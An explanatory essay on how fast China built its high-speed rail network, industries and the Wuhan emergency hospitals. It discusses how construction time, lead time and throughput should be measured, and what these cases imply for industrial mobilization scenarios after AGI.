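# How fast China built its railways, solar and battery industries, shipyards and emergency hospitals, and what that says about mobilization after AGI

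## How to time a state-directed buildout

A state-directed buildout is a large expansion of infrastructure or industry that a government steers with plans, credit, land and subsidies, whether the firms doing the building are public or private. China has carried out several since the early 2000s, including a national high-speed rail network, the world's largest solar, battery and shipbuilding industries and, on a much smaller scale, the emergency hospitals that workers in Wuhan built within days in early 2020.

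This record now comes up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines the United States and China opening special economic zones where officials waive red tape and AI directs the work. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month, and their economy would double in about a year even without outside trade. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls China a "command economy" and cites its solar power and high-speed rail as signs that it will lead in putting AI to use. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in a rapid industrial expansion. Whether China's past buildouts support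 any of this depends on how officials got them done and how their speed is measured.

### How Chinese officials steer a buildout

The best-known instrument is the five-year plan. Chinese planners copied the first one from the Soviet Union in 1953. The modern version is closer to a long statement of priorities, some of which come with money and permits, and it sets no production quotas for individual factories.

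Work on a five-year plan can begin two years before publication, according to China Economic Review's *China’s latest five-year plan could be its last*, which draws on research by Sebastian Heilmann and Oliver Melton. The Communist Party's Central Committee usually approves an outline proposal in the autumn before the plan period. The National Development and Reform Commission, the top planning agency, coordinates the drafting among several hundred agencies and institutions. Every regional government down to the county level and every industry then writes its own five-year plan, according to South China Morning Post's *How China’s five-year plan, an overhang from the Soviet era, has evolved*.

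The current plan covers 2026 to 2030. *China approves 2026–2030 blueprint to drive next phase of modernization* (Awan, 2026) counts 109 major projects and 20 numerical targets in it, of which only eight are binding. The implementation chapter of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, ties binding targets to public services, the environment and security, and makes named departments responsible for them. Industrial development, including the factory growth that matters in the AGI scenarios, comes under the non-binding targets, for which the government undertakes only to create favourable conditions.

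Large named projects get faster approval and priority for land, sea area and central government money. The same chapter provides for projects that will undergo "preliminary work" during the plan period and start construction only when conditions are ripe. A railway or a dam can therefore spend years in the planning system before construction starts.

Local governments do most of the steering. China has 31 provincial-level governments, 333 prefectures (mostly cities with their surrounding countryside), 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships, and the party's Organization Department manages officials' careers at every level. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 distinct policies through about 3.7 million government documents. Of the policies that local governments were carrying out between 2004 and 2020, 82% had begun as local initiatives. About three quarters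 of those spread from one locality to another without the central government taking them up. For much of the period, officials who pioneered new policies were more likely to be promoted, which gave them a personal reason to try.

In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies among 3 million documents from 2000 to 2022. They found that city governments follow higher levels of government in choosing which industries to back, and follow more closely where city leaders face fiercer competition for promotion. This is compatible with the previous, seemingly opposite result because choosing an industry is a different decision from choosing how to attract it. Central and provincial leaders signal that, say, batteries matter. Cities then work out what to offer a battery company, and richer cities tend to invent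 the tools that other cities, and eventually higher levels of government, copy. Early in an industry's life, the offers aim to get firms to set up at all. Later they shift towards research and gathering suppliers in one place.

The offers include cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates that these cost about 4% of GDP a year for favoured sectors. Of these tools, local governments have the most control over land, because they sell the right to build on it. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* identifies a systematic bias towards low prices for industrial land, and adds that officials routinely ask state-owned companies to sell inputs below market price to firms in key sectors. Credit comes from state-owned commercial banks and from policy banks such as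 the China Development Bank, which exist to lend for government priorities. Cities also borrow through companies they set up to do so, called local government financing vehicles, so a mayor can start building well before the revenue exists.

Both private and state-owned firms receive this support. State-owned companies build the railways and many of the ships, while private companies make most of the solar panels, batteries and electric cars. The private companies pick their own technology, undercut each other on price, and sometimes fail. According to the plan, the market plays "the decisive role in resource allocation". That is hard to take at face value given all the cheap land and credit, but "command economy" is a poor description too, because the central government doesn't tell each battery maker how many cells to produce.

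Officials make it cheap to enter an industry, and many firms then enter. Fang and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they matched policies to company data. Support clearly raised the number of new firms, but its link with productivity was mixed and weak. Such a system would probably produce many factories quickly, including some bad ones and some with no customers (overcapacity).

Projecting this forward is harder because the system has been changing since about 2013. Luo and colleagues found that the share of top-down policies in local portfolios rose by 40% after that, and that promotion began to go to officials who carried out central policies most actively. They also found that top-down industrial policies suited local conditions less well and did less for industrial growth. The National Development Planning Law, which the legislature passed on 12 March 2026, continues in the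 same direction. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) describes the law as returning to the centre the discretion local governments and ministries once had to adjust plans, although the rules that would link plans to budgets are still underdeveloped. The report also cites the economist Zhou Li'an, who thinks officials now face so many goals at once that some have stopped trying.

The railways and solar factories of 2005 to 2020 came partly from rivalry between local officials, which central leaders have since reined in. It isn't clear whether that change would help or hurt in an emergency. Rivalry also made officials reluctant to adopt a good idea if a competitor for the same promotion would get the credit, and central orders remove that problem. Luo and colleagues judged the net effect of centralization to be negative, but they measured outcomes such as output, patents and exports in ordinary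 years. Central control might work much better when there is a single overriding wartime goal.

### Five measures of speed

Three of the useful measures apply to a single project. Construction time runs from groundbreaking to first use. Total lead time runs from the first serious decision or plan to first use, so it includes design, approval, financing and whatever the builders had to learn. Ramp-up is the time from a factory's first product to its full planned output.

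Total lead time is the hardest of these to measure because people can disagree about which decision was the first serious one. An enthusiast can make a buildout look faster by choosing a late start date, and a sceptic can make it look slower by counting from a minister's speech twenty years earlier. A reasonable rule is to start counting when a government or company first committed money or staff to the project.

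The other two measures apply to a whole industry. Throughput is how much gets finished per year across all the projects running in parallel. Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*T* times as large after *T* years; setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth rate)

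Output that grows 100% a year doubles in one year. At 26% a year it doubles in three years, and at 7.2% in ten. The formula also makes it easier to compare growth figures reported in different forms. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, lists American fighter aircraft production as growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War's demand shock and 2.8-fold a year after it, which means the doubling time fell from about three years to about eight months.

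Doubling times mislead in two common situations: when production starts from a small base, and when people confuse a stock with a flow. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid robot production has been doubling every 6 months and robotic arm production only every 8 years or so, but they regard the humanoid trend as probably anomalous. The world made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, against 570,000 arms. As an example of the second situation, suppose a country lays 2,000 kilometres of railway every year. Its network doubles in one year when it is 2,000 kilometres long but takes ten years to double when it is 20,000 kilometres long, even though the rate of construction is the same.

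### One factory, three speeds

In an invented example, a province puts a factory for robot gearboxes into its five-year plan in March 2021, with a planned output of 120,000 gearboxes a year, and assigns staff to it. Finding a company, settling the design, clearing the land, arranging loans and ordering machine tools takes 30 months. Builders break ground in September 2023. The factory makes its first gearbox in July 2024 and reaches full output in January 2026.

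| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking, September 2023 | First gearbox, July 2024 | 10 months |
| Plan, March 2021 | First gearbox, July 2024 | 40 months |
| Plan, March 2021 | Full output, January 2026 | 58 months |

All three figures are true. The first is the construction time and the second is the total lead time. The third adds the 18 months of ramp-up and is almost six times the first.

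If monthly output rises in a straight line from zero to 10,000 gearboxes over the 18-month ramp-up, the factory makes about 40,000 in its first year. Someone who read in July 2024 that a plant for 120,000 gearboxes a year had been built in ten months, and expected that many by the following July, would get a third of them.

The ten-month construction figure is still useful when a factory is being copied. Suppose the province orders a second, identical factory. The design exists, the suppliers have the drawings, and the first factory can train the workers. The paperwork might now take 6 months and the ramp-up 9, so the copy would reach full output 25 months after the decision instead of 58. Construction time plus a short ramp-up is about the right guide for copies of something that already works, but total lead time plus the full ramp-up is a better guide for a product that nobody in the country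 has made before. Much of the disagreement about Chinese speed is about which of these two cases a future mobilization (a government's redirection of much of the economy to an urgent new purpose) would resemble.

### Many slow projects at once

High throughput doesn't require fast projects. Imagine that Country A takes six years to build a power station and starts 20 of them every year, while Country B takes three years and starts two. Once both programmes are running steadily, A has 120 stations under construction and finishes 20 a year. B has six under construction and finishes two. A completes ten times as many, although each one takes twice as long. In general, for a steady programme,

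throughput = projects under way / time per project

Now suppose both governments suddenly double the number of power stations they start. B gets its first extra station after three years. A gets its first after six, unless it can speed up the stations already under way by moving crews and equipment between them. A's throughput is good evidence that it has many engineers, cranes and cement works, which would help a lot in a long mobilization, but it is a poor guide to how soon anything new would appear.

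### Errors to look for in a quoted speed

The most common mistake is to measure from groundbreaking instead of from the decision to build. Claims that something was "built in" a number of days or months make this mistake when they give no date for the decision. The usual example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which Denain and Rivière report took 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production. That figure makes the project look faster because it leaves out the earlier approvals and land deal and the later ramp-up. Tesla was also already making the same car in California.

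When people present throughput as project speed, they usually say "one every so many days", a figure they get by dividing 365 by the number of completions in a year. Country A in the example above opens a power station every 18 days, but every power station there has taken at least six years.

People often quote a plant's nameplate capacity, the most it could produce on paper, as if it were output. The signs are a round number, the words "capacity" or "will produce", and no sales or production figure beside it. This also happens outside China. Agility Robotics, an American company, has said it aims to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year at its RoboFab plant, but Denain and Rivière put actual production at about 150 to 500. Utilization (actual output divided by nameplate capacity) is therefore between 1.5% and 5%.

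Picking only successes is the hardest error to spot, because each individual figure may be accurate. The signs are a superlative, or a single named project with no mention of how many others were attempted. Denain and Rivière say that a new factory in China can take as little as 6 to 9 months and that 10 to 12 is usual, but people tend to repeat the lower range. The same error occurs in accounts of whole industries. Fang and colleagues found that cities that imitated the sectors of pioneering cities often gained nothing from it, or did worse. A history of Chinese solar power or electric cars that follows only the pioneers leaves out those cities, along with the industries where officials used the same tools with little result.

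## Timing the high-speed rail network

High-speed rail is the easiest of China's buildouts to time, because every line has a public opening day and the railways publish the length of the network each year. The country's first line for speeds of 350 kilometres (km) an hour opened between Beijing and Tianjin in August 2008. *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, a World Bank study (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019), gives 25,162 km of high-speed line at the end of 2017. *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the national operator's figures of 37,900 km at the end of 2020 and 50,400 km at the end of 2025, including 2,862 km opened in 2025.

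About 10,000 km of the 2017 total was designed for speeds of 300 to 350 km/h, and the other 15,000 km for 200 to 250 km/h. So most of the network was fast by ordinary standards but well short of the 350 km/h that people tend to picture.

Between 2008 and 2017, builders opened an average of about 2,500 km a year. The table covers the years after that, and its last row uses the operator's target of about 60,000 km by 2030.

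| Period | Length at start | Length at end | Added per year | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 to end of 2020 | 25,162 km | 37,900 km | 4,250 km | 14.6% | 5 years |
| End of 2020 to end of 2025 | 37,900 km | 50,400 km | 2,500 km | 5.9% | 12 years |
| End of 2025 to 2030 (target) | 50,400 km | 60,000 km | 1,900 km | 3.5% | 20 years |

The doubling time has lengthened partly because the network is larger, but builders are also opening less track each year. Yearly additions fell by about 40% between the first row and the second, and the target implies a further fall. The planning agency's figure is slightly higher, at about 10,000 km of new high-speed line in five years, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology* (2026). Xinhua's *China adds 1,625 km of new rail lines* (2026) reports a projection of 70,000 km by 2035, which implies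 a pace near 2,000 km a year after those five years.

This slowdown looks like a choice. High-speed trains already reach 97% of Chinese cities with more than 500,000 people, according to Railway Pro's *China's high-speed rail tightens global lead*. The operator also has large debts, and some lines have few passengers. The earlier rate of 4,250 km a year is probably the better guide to what China could build in an emergency, if the crews and machinery from those years are still available.

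### Before the first line opened

*Planning Like a State* (Yan 2020) argues that the Chinese state failed to develop its railways both under Mao and in the first 25 years of economic reform, up to 2002. In 1993 Chinese passenger trains averaged 48 km/h. China had one-party rule throughout, so that alone can't explain how fast it later built the high-speed network.

China began preparing for high-speed rail during the slow years. In 1990 the Ministry of Railways proposed a fast line from Beijing to Shanghai. From 1997 to 2007 it ran six "speed-up" campaigns on existing track, the last of which upgraded about 6,000 km and introduced trains that could reach 250 km/h. Between August 1999 and October 2003 it built a new 404 km passenger line from Qinhuangdao to Shenyang in the north-east, which engineers used as a testing ground. Shanghai tried the main alternative, magnetic levitation (maglev),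 on a 30 km airport line. Lawrence and colleagues judge that line a technical success, but it was very expensive and maglev trains could not run on the rest of the railway.

China still had no domestic high-speed train reliable enough for daily service, although a Chinese prototype had reached 321 km/h on the Qinhuangdao–Shenyang line in 2002. In June 2004 the ministry invited bids for 200 trains, on condition that foreign manufacturers work with Chinese partners and transfer their technology. The Japanese group led by Kawasaki won an order for 60. It shipped three complete trains and six kits for assembly in China, and its Chinese partner made the other 51 using the transferred technology and both Chinese and imported parts. By 2008 that partner was building new versions without Kawasaki. Siemens refused to lower its price in 2004 and won no order, but it won one the next year with a cheaper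 offer.

The Chinese programme therefore began with four decades of Japanese operating experience, plus what French and German engineers had learned. Chinese lead times exclude the years spent gaining that knowledge, whatever start date is used. A country that wanted to mass-produce something nobody had yet made to work would have no experienced supplier to learn from.

In 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved the first national plan for a high-speed network, with a target of 12,000 km by 2020. Planners raised the 2020 target to 16,000 km in 2008 and to 30,000 km in 2016, and the network exceeded even that last target by almost 8,000 km. The early targets left out some regional lines that the later totals include, so the overshoot is somewhat smaller than it looks. Lawrence and colleagues attribute much of the speed to officials rarely changing a railway plan after approving it.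 The revisions don't really contradict this, because they all raised the target, so a contractor who bought equipment based on the 2004 plan ended up with more work than the plan had called for.

The 2008 revision coincided with the global financial crisis, when Beijing wanted to spend money quickly. Railway construction spending rose from about $26 billion in 2007 to $88 billion in 2009. This was the closest China's railway building came to a sudden mobilization, and officials already had an approved national plan, domestic train factories and major lines under construction when it began.

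### Beijing to Shanghai, from first study to first train

The 1,318 km line between Beijing and Shanghai shows how much the choice of starting date matters. The dates below come from a chronology in Beijing Review (2011), except the opening date, 30 June 2011, which comes from Our China Story (2024).

| Event | Date | Time until opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Railways drafts a proposal | December 1990 | 20 years 6 months |
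| State Council approves a feasibility study and the ministry sets up an office for it | December 1994 | 16 years 6 months |
| State Council approves construction | February 2006 | 5 years 4 months |
| Construction begins | April 2008 | 3 years 2 months |
| Crews finish laying track | November 2010 | 7 months |

Measured from the government's first commitment of money or staff, the feasibility office in December 1994, the total lead time was sixteen and a half years. That is about five times as long as construction took. Railway Technology's *Chinese trains* reports 38 months from groundbreaking to first train, with more than 130,000 workers and engineers on the job, or roughly 100 per kilometre.

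Most of the difference was time spent arguing. Tan (2011), in *Ambitious plan overcame debate and difficulties*, describes a dispute over cost and timing that lasted until 1997, when the government decided to build the line, and "the earlier the better". Engineers then disagreed about whether to use maglev. Supporters of wheeled trains pointed out that such trains could continue onto the existing network, but the ministry's consultants didn't settle on wheels until September 2003. After the State Council approved construction, it took another 26 months to assess the feasibility report and set up a company before building began.

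A government in a hurry could have skipped much of this, so the work need not have taken sixteen and a half years. But it could not have started building in 1997 and finished in 2000, because China had no suitable trains and no experience of building such a line. A fairer estimate of the learning time might be the nine years from August 1999, when work began on the Qinhuangdao–Shenyang test line, to August 2008, when the Beijing–Tianjin line opened.

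Later lines needed far less preparation. Lawrence and colleagues found that it usually takes under a year to get from the start of the main feasibility study to the start of construction. That figure leaves out the earlier work of choosing routes for the national plan and the preliminary study that each project had until 2015. The difference from Beijing–Shanghai is still very large, mostly because later projects repeated work done on earlier ones.

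### Why construction went quickly

The World Bank (2012) identified three main causes: power and resources concentrated in one organization, strong technical capacity, and a programme big enough for standard designs and economies of scale. The organization at the time was the Ministry of Railways, which planned and financed the lines, managed their construction and ran the trains. It had six design institutes with around 4,000 employees each. The Hindu quotes the World Bank's estimate that these institutes could produce a feasibility report in 6 to 12 months, while most countries needed up to two years.

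The designers also had fewer decisions to make. For a 350 km/h line, the national standard specifies tracks five metres apart, curves with a radius of at least 7,000 metres in normal terrain, and track laid on concrete instead of gravel. Similar rules cover bridges, tunnels, signals and the layout of the building site.

Viaducts benefited most from this. Global Construction Review's *Why China can build high speed rail so cheaply* says workers cast the bridge beams in temporary yards along the route, in standard lengths of 24 or 32 metres. A special vehicle with up to 18 axles then carries each beam up to 8 km to its place. A kilometre of viaduct has about 31 of the longer spans, so building 100 km means repeating nearly the same job about 3,100 times, which makes the work more like factory production than ordinary bridge building.

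Viaducts use less farmland and displace fewer people than embankments do, which makes land easier to get. The financing also helps, because a joint venture between the central government and the provinces usually owns each line, so the government that has to clear the route is a part-owner. A province often pays for its share by contributing land. According to Construction Management's *Why China can build high speed rail so cheaply*, land and resettlement come to less than 8% of project cost in China, while site work and rights of way take 17.6% in California. The article also points out that an authoritarian state can move people cheaply. A democracy would find this harder to copy than any other cause of China's speed.

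Tunnelling is harder to speed up. Chinese crews advance 5 to 10 metres a day, which Global Construction Review considers fast. The new line from Yichang to Xingshan, in the mountains of central China, has a 16.9 km tunnel. Digging it from one end at 10 metres a day would take more than four and a half years, and digging from both ends would take over two. On a mountain line, one tunnel can determine the opening date, no matter how many beams are ready in the yards.

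The steady supply of new projects lowered construction costs. Contractors could afford specialized machines because they would use them on several lines, and experienced teams moved directly from one site to the next. Project managers usually stayed until a line was finished. Lawrence and colleagues describe one construction company where a manager's bonus could reach 150% of basic salary, depending on safety, quality, finances and punctuality.

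A study of 60 Chinese projects found that 350 km/h lines cost an average of 139 million yuan per km ($20.6 million), 250 km/h lines 114 million ($16.9 million) and 200 km/h lines 104 million ($15.4 million), in 2017 prices. It estimated that these costs were at least 40% below Europe's, but the European figure rests on only ten lines, and Chinese projects with the same design speed could differ in cost by a factor of two. The World Bank's earlier *Cost of High Speed Rail in China One Third Lower* (2014) gave costs of $17–21 million per km in China and $25–39 million in Europe, and an estimate of up to $56 million in California. Low wages explain some of the gap.

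More recent figures are hard to compare with these. The railways invested 901.5 billion yuan in 2025 and opened 3,109 km of line of all kinds, or about 290 million yuan per km, but that investment also covers trains, upgrades and lines that will open later. Costs may well have risen as construction has moved into the mountains, though this calculation can't establish that.

### A comparison with Japan

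Japan built the world's first high-speed railway, the 515 km line from Tokyo to Osaka, in 65 months, between April 1959 and October 1964. China's test line from Qinhuangdao to Shenyang took 50 months for 404 km. Both countries completed about 8 km a month on their first attempt, forty years apart and under very different governments. Engineers had started digging tunnels for an earlier version of Japan's line in the 1940s, before the war stopped them.

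The Beijing–Shanghai line was built much faster, at 34 km a month. However, distance per month makes construction of a long line look faster, because crews can work on every section at once and the total time depends mostly on the slowest section. Construction took 38 months in China in 2008–11, compared with 65 months in Japan in 1959–64. This was a real improvement, but Chinese builders had better machines and half a century of other people's experience.

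The gap is much wider in the total length of line added. According to International Union of Railways figures reproduced by Railway Pro, Europe's entire high-speed network grew from 11,990 km in 2021 to 12,545 km in 2023, a gain of 555 km. China added 4,916 km over the same two years, almost nine times as much. China builds each line faster than most countries do, but it stands out more for how many lines it builds at the same time.

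### Dozens of lines at once

On 28 September 2026 China opened four high-speed lines. Their lengths, as given in Xinhua's *China opens four high-speed rail lines, expanding national network* (2026), add up to 1,142 km. Four separate teams had worked for years in four different regions to build them, so the one-day total could give an exaggerated impression of how fast they were built.

Turned around, the throughput formula gives the length under construction. Builders opened 2,500 km a year in 2021–25. If a typical line takes four to five years, then

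2,500 km a year × 4 to 5 years = 10,000 to 12,500 km under construction at once

The International Union of Railways' 2024 atlas, which lists 8,656 km under construction in China, provides a check on this. Dividing by 2,500 km a year gives about three and a half years per line, slightly less than assumed and close to the 38 months for Beijing–Shanghai. The atlas also lists 16 planned lines with an average length of 235 km. If the lines under construction were similar in length, there were about 37 of them.

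In the peak years, China opened 4,250 km of line a year. At three and a half years per line, that required having nearly 15,000 km under construction at once, more than the whole European high-speed network. Chinese builders took about a decade to reach that scale, as suppliers expanded and crews finished one line and started another. If Beijing decided tomorrow to return to that rate, the first additional lines would open around 2031, after a year of studies and three and a half years of building, or sooner if planners already had designs ready.

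### The Wenzhou crash

On 23 July 2011, three weeks after the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, one high-speed train ran into the back of another near the eastern city of Wenzhou. Forty people died and nearly 200 were injured.

According to Railway Gazette's summary of the official investigation, a fuse in a signal assembly failed during a violent thunderstorm. The signal showed green when it should have shown red, and the equipment that detects trains on that section of track stopped working. A technician spotted three other faulty signals but missed this one. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, told the driver of the first train to go ahead slowly. The faulty signalling brought the train to a halt, and the driver couldn't reach the dispatcher by radio. The control centre's display showed an empty track, so the dispatcher let the second train proceed. The first train got moving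 again after more than seven minutes and reappeared on the display, less than a minute before the collision.

Investigators blamed serious design flaws in the signalling equipment, sloppy management and the mishandling of the lightning strike, and held 54 people responsible. According to *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011), they assigned the main leadership responsibility to the former railway minister, Liu Zhijun, and a senior engineer, Zhang Shuguang. Both men had lost their posts before the crash in separate disciplinary investigations, Liu over corruption charges. The new minister had already warned in April 2011 that corruption might have compromised safety on some projects.

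The evidence that haste killed the passengers is stronger than the evidence that bribery did. Railway Gazette reports that the investigators discussed whether rapid construction had contributed to the faults, and it does not list bribery among the causes. The equipment that failed was part of a new control system with a basic design flaw, which more testing might have caught. The engineer Sun (2012) drew similar lessons in *The important revelation of "7·23" passenger train accident*, calling for tighter control over how the railways develop and approve new products, better emergency response and a more orderly pace of construction. Standard designs save time on every line, but a flaw in one affects all the lines that use it.

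According to Xin, the government responded with a two-month safety check from 24 July, and the State Council decided on 10 August to lower the speed of high-speed trains. Officials also briefly halted some construction projects, but crews had completed the 2,105 km route from Beijing to Guangzhou by December 2012.

In 2012 the World Bank credited the concentrated power of the Ministry of Railways for the speed of construction. The government broke up the ministry in 2013, giving safety and standards to a regulator and the trains and building programme to a state-owned company. Control within the company remained highly centralized, and construction was fastest from 2018 to 2020, after the breakup.

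## What the ten-day hospitals show

China's railway builders had years of plans to work from, but Wuhan had very little warning before COVID-19 patients filled its hospitals in January 2020. Officials ordered two new hospitals for infectious patients, Huoshenshan ("Fire God Mountain") and Leishenshan ("Thunder God Mountain"). State media streamed the construction live to millions of viewers, and the ten-day hospital became a favourite example of Chinese speed.

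Sources disagree about Huoshenshan's floor area and Leishenshan's start date. Building Design + Construction's *China builds 645,000-sf coronavirus hospital in 10 days* repeats a press figure for Huoshenshan equal to about 60,000 square metres. The engineering literature, including *Rapid construction and advanced technology for a Covid-19 field hospital in Wuhan* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), puts it at about 34,000. Published start dates for Leishenshan range from 25 to 27 January. The table uses 26 January, from the construction schedule reproduced in *Modular composite building in urgent emergency engineering projects* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2021).

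| | Huoshenshan | Leishenshan |
|---|---|---|
| City orders the hospital | 23 January | 25 January |
| Construction begins | 23 January, 10 p.m. | 26 January |
| Handover | 2 February | 6 February |
| First patients | 3 or 4 February | 8 February |
| Fully open | 7 February | 20 February |
| Floor area | about 34,000 m² | 79,900 m² |
| Planned beds | 1,000 | 1,600 |

The ten-day figure covers the time from the first digging to the handover. From the city's decision to the first patient, Huoshenshan took 11 or 12 days and Leishenshan took 14. Leishenshan then took another 12 days to open fully. Both hospitals still opened very quickly for their size.

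### Day by day

Huoshenshan had the worse site, a patch of mud and hillside beside a lake, with height differences of up to 10 metres. The city gave the job to China Construction Third Engineering Bureau, a state-owned contractor, on 23 January, and machines were levelling the ground that night. According to *Strategic management and risk control of emergency hospital construction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), levelling alone would normally take a month or two. Crews moved about 150,000 cubic metres of earth and relocated gas lines, with only one main road to the site.

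They then covered the ground with a plastic membrane to keep contaminated water out of the soil and the lake. The main structure went up between 29 January and 1 February. Electricians and telecoms companies worked alongside the builders from 31 January, and the army took over the hospital on 2 February. Site workers told the magazine Caixin that only one of the four zones opened at first and the other three followed on 7 February.

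Leishenshan was more than twice as large, but most of it stood on a car park left over from the 2019 Military World Games, which already had a concrete surface 30 centimetres thick. Crews finished levelling on 27 January, and the next day they completed the pipe trenches and started laying the membrane. By 1 February the foundations and power supply were ready, and cranes had set down 60% of the roughly 3,000 prefabricated rooms, each the size of a shipping container. That works out to roughly 450 rooms a day. By 4 February, 96.5% of the rooms were installed.

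Ventilation was a harder problem than the walls. An infectious-disease ward needs lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows in and doesn't carry the virus out. According to *Ultra-rapid delivery of specialty field hospitals to combat COVID-19* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the designers compared four arrangements of air inlets and outlets. In a computer simulation of one arrangement, fresh air crossed the room, turned at the far wall and passed over the two beds before leaving through a filter.

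This work continued after the official handover. A doctor named Liu told the Chinese State Council's website that many parts of the hospital still had no medical instruments when Liu arrived on 9 February. Staff and technicians got the negative-pressure wards ready in a day and a half.

### What was ready beforehand

During the SARS epidemic of 2003, Beijing built an emergency hospital at Xiaotangshan, on the outskirts of the city. It took six days, according to *China builds coronavirus emergency hospitals with modular construction* (Gonzalez, 2020). Huoshenshan's builders received the Xiaotangshan drawings on the day they got the job. Leishenshan's designers also used its "fishbone" plan, in which staff move along a central spine and patients enter the wards from the outside. Xiaotangshan's rooms hadn't fully met medical standards, so the Wuhan teams also knew what to improve.

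That is why the design took so little time. Bailiss reports in *Leishenshan Hospital* that the architects fixed the base layout within 12 hours and that construction started on the second day. They had largely finished the drawings within 60 hours, then stayed on site and changed them as the work went on. They resized the whole project three times. For areas that needed bigger rooms, such as intensive care, they used only five types of steel member so that factories could make the parts faster.

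The rooms were prefabricated cabins, a standard product that Chinese builders already used widely, and the architects designed around whatever sizes the factories could deliver. *Ultrafast-Track Wuhan Hospitals Accept First Patients, But More Beds Needed*, in the construction trade magazine ENR, describes the same process at Huoshenshan, where designers kept altering the drawings to suit the units suppliers had available.

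Labour was a bigger problem, because construction started on the eve of the Chinese New Year holiday. The authorities moved 1,400 workers from five other building projects in Wuhan to start levelling the Huoshenshan site, and one labour contractor toured nearby towns and villages by bus to collect more. At Leishenshan, Luo and colleagues report more than 15,000 workers on the busiest day, while Bailiss gives a peak of 10,000.

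The hospitals were built with little of the usual paperwork. Many of the main participants were state-owned, so they could bypass ordinary permits. Hundreds of suppliers and subcontractors started work with little or no contract negotiation, whereas in most countries a contractor would want to know who was paying before sending a thousand machines.

The government found medical staff much as it found builders. Most Chinese doctors work for public hospitals, and the National Health Commission could assemble and send a team from another province within 24 hours. Leishenshan eventually received 19 teams with 933 doctors and 2,312 nurses (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *The health and economic impact of constructing temporary field hospitals to meet*). But only 143 health workers were there on the first day, and beds came into use gradually as more teams arrived.

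### Defects, cost and use

Leishenshan's roof shows what can go wrong when construction overtakes design. Two of its designers tell the story in the Architectural Society of China's *Management of Emergency Epidemic Response Projects* (2020). They first drew a sloping steel roof, then switched to using the containers' flat tops because time was short and materials were hard to buy. After a water test and a rainstorm, builders had to add more waterproofing, and they eventually put a sloping steel roof on top.

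The hospital also had too small a share of intensive-care beds. Only 59 of the 1,396 beds usable in practice were for intensive care, although Leishenshan came to specialize in severe and critical cases. Of the 66 patients who arrived in critical condition, 46 went to general wards first, and 27 of those later moved to intensive care. One patient died in a general ward because of delayed treatment, though that patient had already been ill for 20 days on arrival. Overall, 2.3% of the hospital's patients died. Cai and colleagues, some of whom worked there, recommend a higher share of intensive-care beds next time.

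The contractor reported no accidents or infections during construction. Caixin later found two workers who tested positive after going home from Huoshenshan. They believed they had caught the virus on site, but nobody confirmed the source.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. ENR gives 300 million yuan ($43 million) for both hospitals, which equals a central government grant announced on 27 January, so it is probably only part of the bill. Cai and colleagues use 1 billion yuan ($142 million) for Huoshenshan. Leishenshan had about one and a half times as many beds, so they scale the cost up to 1.5 billion yuan ($213 million). This scaling is crude, and their total leaves out donated equipment and the staff's regular salaries.

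Leishenshan treated 2,011 patients in 67 days, at an average cost of about 807,000 yuan ($115,000) each. Construction accounted for 92% of that. The number of patients rose from 21 on the first day to 1,240 on 9 March, or 89% of usable beds. The median stay was 19 days, and if that was close to the average, then

2,011 patients × 19 days / (1,396 beds × 67 days) = about 41% utilization

An emergency hospital should have spare beds for most of its life, but the city still paid for capacity it needed for only a few weeks. Both hospitals closed in mid-April 2020. Officials kept them on standby at first, but Bailiss writes that Leishenshan has since been stood down and that its light modules were not durable enough for long-term use.

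### Converted halls in Wuhan and London

Most of Wuhan's emergency beds came from converting existing buildings, which was simpler than building new hospitals. From 3 February, workers turned exhibition halls, stadiums and other large buildings into "shelter hospitals" for patients with mild symptoms. The city had 16 of them by March, according to the Asian Development Bank. *Analysis of factors affecting the construction duration of public health emergency medical facilities* (Zhao and He, 2023) lists beds, workers and building times for 30 Chinese projects. The comparison below adds up its figures.

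| | Huoshenshan and Leishenshan | 14 converted buildings in Hubei province |
|---|---|---|
| Beds | 2,600 | about 17,500 |
| Construction workers | 14,500 | about 6,600 |
| Building time | 10 and 12 days | 1 to 8 days, median 2 |
| Patients | severe cases | mild cases |

The conversions produced about 15 times as many beds per worker. They offered much less care but freed space elsewhere for sicker patients. One exhibition hall, the Wuhan Living Room, treated more than 1,700 patients in a month, according to *Practice in Information Technology Support for Fangcang Shelter Hospital during COVID-19 Epidemic*.

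Britain's NHS Nightingale hospital in London had 500 beds ready in nine days, inside an existing building. Wuhan's converted halls are a closer match for it than Leishenshan, with which it is sometimes compared, and most of them were set up faster and were larger. Even that comparison is loose, because beds for sicker patients take longer to equip. *Setting up a temporary isolation tent site for asymptomatic COVID-19 positive male migrant workers* describes how Qatar also had the first 1,420 beds of an isolation camp ready within 10 days, in air-conditioned tents.

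So China isn't the only country that can produce hundreds of emergency beds in about a week, but it's plausible that few others could build something like Leishenshan from the ground up in 12 days. Bailiss finds it hard to imagine that many nations have the necessary supply chain, skills and power to act quickly.

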